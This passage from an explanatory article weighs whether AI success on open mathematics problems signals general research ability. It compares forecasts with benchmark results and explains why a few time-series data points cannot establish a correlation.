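If solved problems are a sign of general ability, other skills should have improved over the same period, and several did. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. According to Todd, most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, well above the average forecast. Models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

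FrontierMath scores came close to Todd's 2030 forecast more than three years early, so AI beat expectations in all three areas. That fits the idea that success in mathematics reflects a general improvement. But a computer can check contest programs by running them, much as Lean checks proofs, so the programming scores also fit Epoch AI's comparison with chess.

Forecasters have sometimes underestimated AI progress more in other areas than in mathematics. In the survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer-use tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The forecasters underestimated performance at hacking by even more.

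The effects on ordinary work have been smaller. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. As most of them expected, AI has not yet had a large effect on economic output or employment. These figures are a poor guide to ability, though, because a model can be good at a task long before many people use it for that.

None of these measurements tests research taste directly, so they neither confirm nor refute Epoch AI's suggestion. Two of the mathematicians who helped choose its problems were cautious even about inferring ability across mathematical research from solved problems. In their commentary for Epoch AI, Bloom wrote that solving the entire collection would put AI at or beyond the research frontier for a certain type of question, but wouldn't necessarily make it superhuman in every aspect of research. Romik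 stressed that solving even the hardest problems wouldn't mean that AI had surpassed people at mathematical research overall. Success on these problems would be even less of a guarantee of ability in biology or economics.

### Why a few dates can't establish a correlation

Mathematical results and METR's measure of software skill both improved during 2026. That is weak evidence that they are linked, because almost every measure of AI went up that year, including spending on it. Measuring both on the same few dates wouldn't help much. With only two dates, for example, the correlation is always +1 or −1 unless one of the quantities stays the same, so it can't show how strongly they are related.

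With only three data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even that threshold is too lenient for measurements taken over time, because two series that both rise steadily will be strongly correlated whether or not they are related.

It would be more informative to give ten models from several companies the same open problems and research tasks, with equal budgets, and see whether the models that did better on the problems also did better on the tasks. With ten models, a correlation above about 0.63 would be significant. The current evidence can't replace this comparison because it mixes different systems. The October proofs came from an unreleased OpenAI model, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from Anthropic's Claude, and the benchmark records belong to whichever model scored highest at the time.
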